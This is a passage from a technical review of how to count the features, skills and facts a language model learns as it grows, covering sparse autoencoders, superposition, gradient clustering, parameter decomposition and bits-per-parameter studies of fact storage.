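Tiling also makes the smooth-function theory hard to distinguish from the discrete-skills theory. If a larger model represents the same manifold in finer detail, an autoencoder might need more entries to reconstruct it. The count would then rise even though the model had no new features.

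### Reconstruction error and rare features

A dictionary never accounts for all of a network's activations. Shi and colleagues report a formula, fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for the share of variance left unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 entries and 22 per cent for a million. The floor of 18.6 per cent is an extrapolation. The remainder may contain rare features, dense patterns that a sparse dictionary fits poorly, and errors made by the autoencoder. Two models with equal feature counts could therefore differ in what the dictionaries leave out.

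Autoencoders can miss features that are present in a model. In a model trained on chess games, the autoencoder's entries scored 0.48 at detecting known properties of the board. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a named property, scored 0.98 on the same activations.

The amount of text sampled also limits which features an autoencoder can find. Suppose every token uses exactly one feature, and the frequency of the $k$th most common feature is proportional to $k^{-1.34}$. In 500 million tokens, a typical amount for training one dictionary, the 100,000th feature would appear about 28 times and the millionth about once. An autoencoder trained on that sample has almost no chance of learning the millionth feature, however large the language model is.

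Adding up counts from different layers creates another error. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out that separate autoencoders will probably identify many of the same features. A deeper model has more layers where the same feature can be counted, so its total would be higher even if it represented no more distinct features than a shallower model.

### Whether scaling laws conflict with superposition

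Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that two common assumptions can't both be true. One is that superposition of sparse features within layers is a complete theory of how networks represent features. The other is that models with the same training data and performance learn the same features.

Katta compares two models with equal numbers of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter as many layers, so it has half as many neurons in total. If each feature belongs to one layer, every layer of B has four times as many features on twice as many neurons, and B packs its features twice as densely. For features that are each active with probability $p$, the theory of recovering sparse signals limits this density to about

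$$\frac{1}{p\,\ln(1/p)}$$

features per neuron, up to a constant. Katta treats this limit as the density that a network will have. Since $p$ is a property of the data, it should be the same for both models, yet their densities differ.

The assumption of equal performance is reasonable, because under Liu and Gore's formula the ratio of width to depth can vary ninefold with little effect on the loss, and Katta's example needs it to vary eightfold. But two models that perform equally well don't necessarily learn the same features.

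The argument also fails if neither model is close to the limit. If features are active 1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 22 features per neuron, ignoring the constant, and model A could have 5 per neuron and model B 10. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that when few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store while still allowing simple linear readout grows exponentially with its width.

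The assumption that each feature belongs to one layer is doubtful too. Crosscoders trained across layers have found dictionary entries with sizeable directions in most layers, although later layers might be rebuilding or amplifying a feature instead of sharing it. If every layer carried all the features, model B would pack them half as densely as model A.

Katta's distinction between what a network can store and what it can compute is better supported. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that a network with fixed depth and numerical precision can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ output features if it must be able to compute any of a large family of logical tasks. This limit is close to the number of parameters in a layer, which is proportional to $m^2$.

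If a similar limit applied to each layer of a language model, Katta's two models would have nearly the same total capacity. The number of features a model can compute could then grow almost in proportion to $N$, as the discrete-skills theory requires, even though the model could store many more. Nobody has shown that the limit applies to language models in this way.

### Neurons as the unit of counting

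Counting neurons avoids the problem of choosing a dictionary size. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as autoencoder entries.

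These findings make neurons attractive for interpretability, but the architecture fixes their number. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of neurons grows as $N^{2/3}$ whatever the model learns. Researchers would need to count distinct functions instead, because several neurons can have the same one. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which switching off a single neuron that detects a type of text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. In the larger model, more neurons may share the same function.

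Neurons with a single function can also exist in a model with strong superposition. Liu and colleagues measured overlap in the output matrix, which is applied to the vector that layers pass along, whereas feed-forward neurons are inside the layers. A fair count could therefore use neurons as fixed points of measurement, but it should group those that respond to the same inputs and have the same effects.

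### A design for a fair count

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by starting with a list of concepts, such as 1,000 names of places, species and chemical elements that range from common to very rare in the Pythia training text. The standard Pythia models all trained on the same text, so a concept's frequency would be the same for every model size.

For each concept and model, researchers would train a probe on the activations and test it on new text. A wider layer gives a probe more inputs, so researchers would need to subtract the score of a probe trained on a random network of the same width. They would also have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check that the model's predictions change as expected, since a network may not use everything a probe can detect.

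The most useful result would be the frequency at which half of the concepts have a working representation. For a tenfold increase in parameters, the theories predict:

- **Discrete skills:** the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 22, unless the amount of training text is the limit.
- **Weak superposition:** it falls by a factor of about 4.7 in each layer, if this mechanism explains the parameter exponent of 0.34.
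- **Strong superposition:** it stays the same, while interference between concepts falls roughly as 1/width.
- **Smooth function:** there is no sharp threshold, and the representations of most concepts become gradually more accurate.

Sparse autoencoders could extend the test to features that nobody thought to list. Using the same dictionary size for every model could hide growth in the number of features, while increasing it in proportion to width could make the number appear to grow when it doesn't. Researchers should train dictionaries of many sizes for each model, tune the sparsity of each dictionary separately, and compare counts at the same level of unexplained error. They should count entries that cover the same manifold as one feature, and count a feature that appears in several layers only once.

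Directions in models of different widths can't be compared directly, so researchers would match dictionary entries by how closely their activations agree on the same text. The match rate between autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds would be the highest rate to expect between models of different sizes. The feature count would be informative about the model only if it levelled off as the dictionary grew.

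## Counting skills and facts across model sizes

Counting the skills or facts a model has learned requires fewer assumptions about its internals than counting its features, because researchers can't count features until they decide what one looks like inside a network. The discrete-skills theory predicts that the number of skills or facts grows in proportion to $N$, and that models learn the most common ones first.

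### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to list the skills of the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million non-embedding parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability of at least 90 per cent, leaving out those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. For each token they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect that prediction. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm then grouped tokens with similar gradients.

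Many of the groups made sense. One contained numbers that continued a numbered list, so its tokens differed but followed the same rule. Another contained line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, though there was usually a coherent reason to predict it in those places.

The researchers choose the number of groups in advance, so it is not a count of skills. The examples above come from a run with 400 groups. The method places each token in only one group, although Michaud and colleagues think most tokens depend on several skills. Because the method takes a lot of computation, they applied it to only one Pythia model, so their results can't show whether larger models have more skills.

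### The slope of the group sizes

The sizes of the groups can still test the theory. If the $k$-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a plot of group size against rank should have a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$ on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. With their parameter exponent for the Pythia models, $\alpha = 0.083$, the theory predicts a slope of −1.08.

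That exponent came from a fit without an irreducible loss term, and Barkeshli and colleagues got nearly twice the value when they included one. The first row below is Michaud and colleagues' comparison. The other two rows are recalculations that are in neither paper.

| Parameter exponent | Predicted slope | Gap from −1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, no irreducible loss: 0.083 | −1.08 | 0.16 |
| Pythia, with irreducible loss: 0.16 | −1.16 | 0.08 |
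| Chinchilla refit: 0.35 | −1.35 | 0.11 |

The refitted Pythia exponent halves the gap, but this hardly strengthens the evidence. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so any parameter exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44 would be consistent with the slope.

The method also failed on multitask sparse parity, where it gave a slope of about −1.1 although the true slope was set to −1.4. If the Pythia estimate is off by the same amount in the same direction, the true slope there is near −1.5, which is too steep to match any of the three exponents.

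Some of the Pythia curves had a sag and a sudden drop, unlike a clean power law. Michaud and colleagues reproduced this shape with artificial gradients that contained a lot of random noise, so noise could explain it. But they also gave the simulated skills power-law frequencies, which means the simulation does not show what the method would find if there were no power law.

The sample was probably too small as well. If skill frequencies fell with rank at the predicted slope of −1.083 and there were infinitely many skills, 10,000 random tokens would include about five examples of the 100th most common skill and, on average, less than one of the 1,000th. Much of the measured slope therefore comes from groups that should contain only a few tokens. A convincing test would need far more tokens and a control in which all skills are equally common.

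### Decomposing the parameters

Newer methods look for a model's mechanisms directly in its parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the list of all a network's parameters, $\theta$, as a sum of vectors of the same length:

$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Training optimizes the vectors $P_c$ so that a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each vector is a candidate for one mechanism, which is close to what Michaud and colleagues mean by a quantum. A single token can use several mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs each example's gradient instead of the parameters, so it resembles gradient clustering but is more flexible.

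The original method took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on large networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the compute it needed and applied it to slightly larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents, and trained these so that the model's output stays about the same when an adversary removes any combination of the subcomponents deemed unnecessary for a given input.

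This requirement should make the pieces easier to count than the entries of a sparse autoencoder. If a method splits one mechanism into several near-copies, removing some of the copies will usually damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than with activation-based methods.

Deciding which subcomponents make up one mechanism is still a problem. In one attention layer, for example, two subcomponents work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They would count as two subcomponents but might count as one skill. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents, but rarely used it because individual subcomponents were usually understandable. A deeper model might also spread the same skill over more matrices, which would raise the number of subcomponents without adding a skill.

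So far, researchers have used these methods to study single small models, and nobody seems to have counted mechanisms at several model sizes. Decomposing the Pythia models would provide that count and directly measure how often a model needs each mechanism.

### How many bits a parameter stores

Facts are easier to count than skills, because researchers can decide exactly which facts a model is trained on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A model can't infer these details, so it has to store them.

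The details of one person amount to 47.6 bits of information. If a trained model's total loss on them is $p$ nats, it has stored

$$47.6 - \frac{p}{\ln 2}$$

bits about that person. Allen-Zhu and Li added the information in the names, summed over everyone and divided by the number of parameters.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. The limit did not depend on depth or width, except that it was slightly lower for one-layer models. It stayed about the same even without the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store facts in transformers. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's details take about 24 parameters.

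This supports the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to $N$, at least for arbitrary facts. The lack of any effect of depth is also consistent with the discrete-skills theory, in which a parameter is worth the same anywhere in the network.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues that separated memorisation from generalisation. It also cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, in which the number of facts a model could store grew linearly with its size. If the true figure is 3.6 instead of 2, a model of any size stores 1.8 times as many facts, which changes the coefficient of a scaling law but not its exponent.

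### Whether every fact costs the same

The figure of 2 bits holds only under good conditions. The last column of this table converts Allen-Zhu and Li's results into the number of parameters needed for one person's details:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 24 |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 48 |
| 1,000 exposures, seven eighths of the text junk | 0.8 | 62 |
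| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | 0.05 | 950 |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 95 |

The number of parameters needed to store a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears and on the other text in the training data. In the theory, a well-trained network uses its capacity for the most useful items first, so junk text should do little harm. In these experiments, junk cut the capacity for useful facts 20-fold when each fact appeared 100 times. Most of the loss disappeared when a special token marked the useful text, as a web address might. The network had enough capacity for the facts but, without the token, did not reliably separate useful text from junk.

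If rarer facts took more parameters to store, the exponents would change. Suppose that, in models trained on the same text, the number of parameters needed per fact doubles for every tenfold drop in exposures, as it did without junk data. With $\alpha = 0.49$, the number needed for the $k$-th fact then grows as about $k^{0.45}$. This is almost the same growth as in the earlier example of rarer skills taking more parameters, so it also gives nearly equal parameter and data exponents.

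But this calculation extends a trend from only two measurements. When the training data included junk, the capacity needed per fact rose about 15-fold over the same range instead of doubling. With unlimited text, every fact would eventually get its 1,000 exposures, and the capacity needed would even out across facts.

Changes to the model had smaller effects. The mixture-of-experts models that Allen-Zhu and Li tested had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, even though each token used 8.8 per cent of those parameters. Li similarly found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge in released models better than the parameters active on each token. Studies that count facts across model sizes should therefore measure size by total parameters.

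### Whether common facts come first

The theory also predicts which facts a larger model adds. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested BLOOM models of different sizes on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people or a strong system trained to answer questions.

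That is much slower than the theory predicts when data are plentiful. With $\alpha = 0.34$, lowering the cutoff from 100 documents per fact to one should take only about 31 times as many parameters. The most likely explanation is that both the training text and the number of parameters limited these models. A model sees a fact with a few dozen documents too few times to store it efficiently, and extra parameters can only partly make up for that.

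Li tested a wider range of model sizes, using 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to the research topics of scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Overall accuracy again rose with the logarithm of model size. Within each tier, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, and the curves for more obscure tiers rose at larger model sizes.

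The theory predicts this order, but the way Li selected questions partly built it into the results. Li removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, and such questions would be evidence against a fixed order of learning. The tiers also rely on how often names appear on the web, which is only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in each model's training data.

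A logarithmic rise in accuracy is compatible with a linear rise in stored facts, because Li's test has the same number of questions in every tier, while rare facts vastly outnumber common ones in the world. If the facts in each tier are ten times rarer than those in the one before, a model has to store many times more facts to move up one tier, yet it gains only one seventh of the marks.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025) gives evidence against the idea that each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. It tested how well language models trained on 10 million words and on 100 million words handled rare words. The models trained on more text had better learned the words that appeared equally often in both datasets. The extra text apparently taught them things about language that made each example of a rare word more useful, so learning one item depended on having learned others.

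This would raise the data exponent. If a model trained on ten times as much text needed only 46 per cent as many examples to learn each skill, the discrete-skills theory would predict equal parameter and data exponents for $\alpha = 0.34$. *LongTail-Swap* measured accuracy, not the number of examples needed, so it can't show whether the effect is that large.

Frequency may also matter more than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, a fact that is ten times rarer needs exactly ten times as much text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rare facts often require disproportionately more data than common ones.

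There is less evidence from training checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that a model learned rare tokens later, but this finding concerns tokens in general, not facts. A better test would question every Pythia model, at many checkpoints, about facts whose frequencies in the training text are known. If the theory is right, facts should appear in nearly the same order during training as they do with increasing model size.

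### Why facts are a favourable case

Checking whether capacity grows linearly with the parameter count $N$ is a weak test of discreteness. A parameter with a fixed number of bits can store only a fixed amount, so capacity can't grow faster than linearly in $N$ under any theory. In the smooth-function theory, the number of cells in a network is also proportional to $N$.

The measure of stored bits can't be used to detect all-or-nothing learning either, because it comes from an average loss. Learning in order of frequency doesn't establish it, since a kernel learner also learns strong patterns before weak ones.

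Arbitrary facts suit the theory because they have so little in common that each must be stored separately. In grammar and arithmetic, by contrast, one general rule can replace many separate items. Li argues that better training methods keep increasing the reasoning ability of models with the same number of parameters, but found no clear increase over time in factual knowledge at a given size. If so, storing a fact may take roughly the same number of parameters across generations of models, while other skills come to need fewer.

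The counts therefore make the discrete-skills theory plausible for the part of the loss that comes from missing facts, provided that the calculation accounts for rarer facts taking more resources to learn. They don't show how large that part is, or that a network learns grammar and reasoning in separate pieces.
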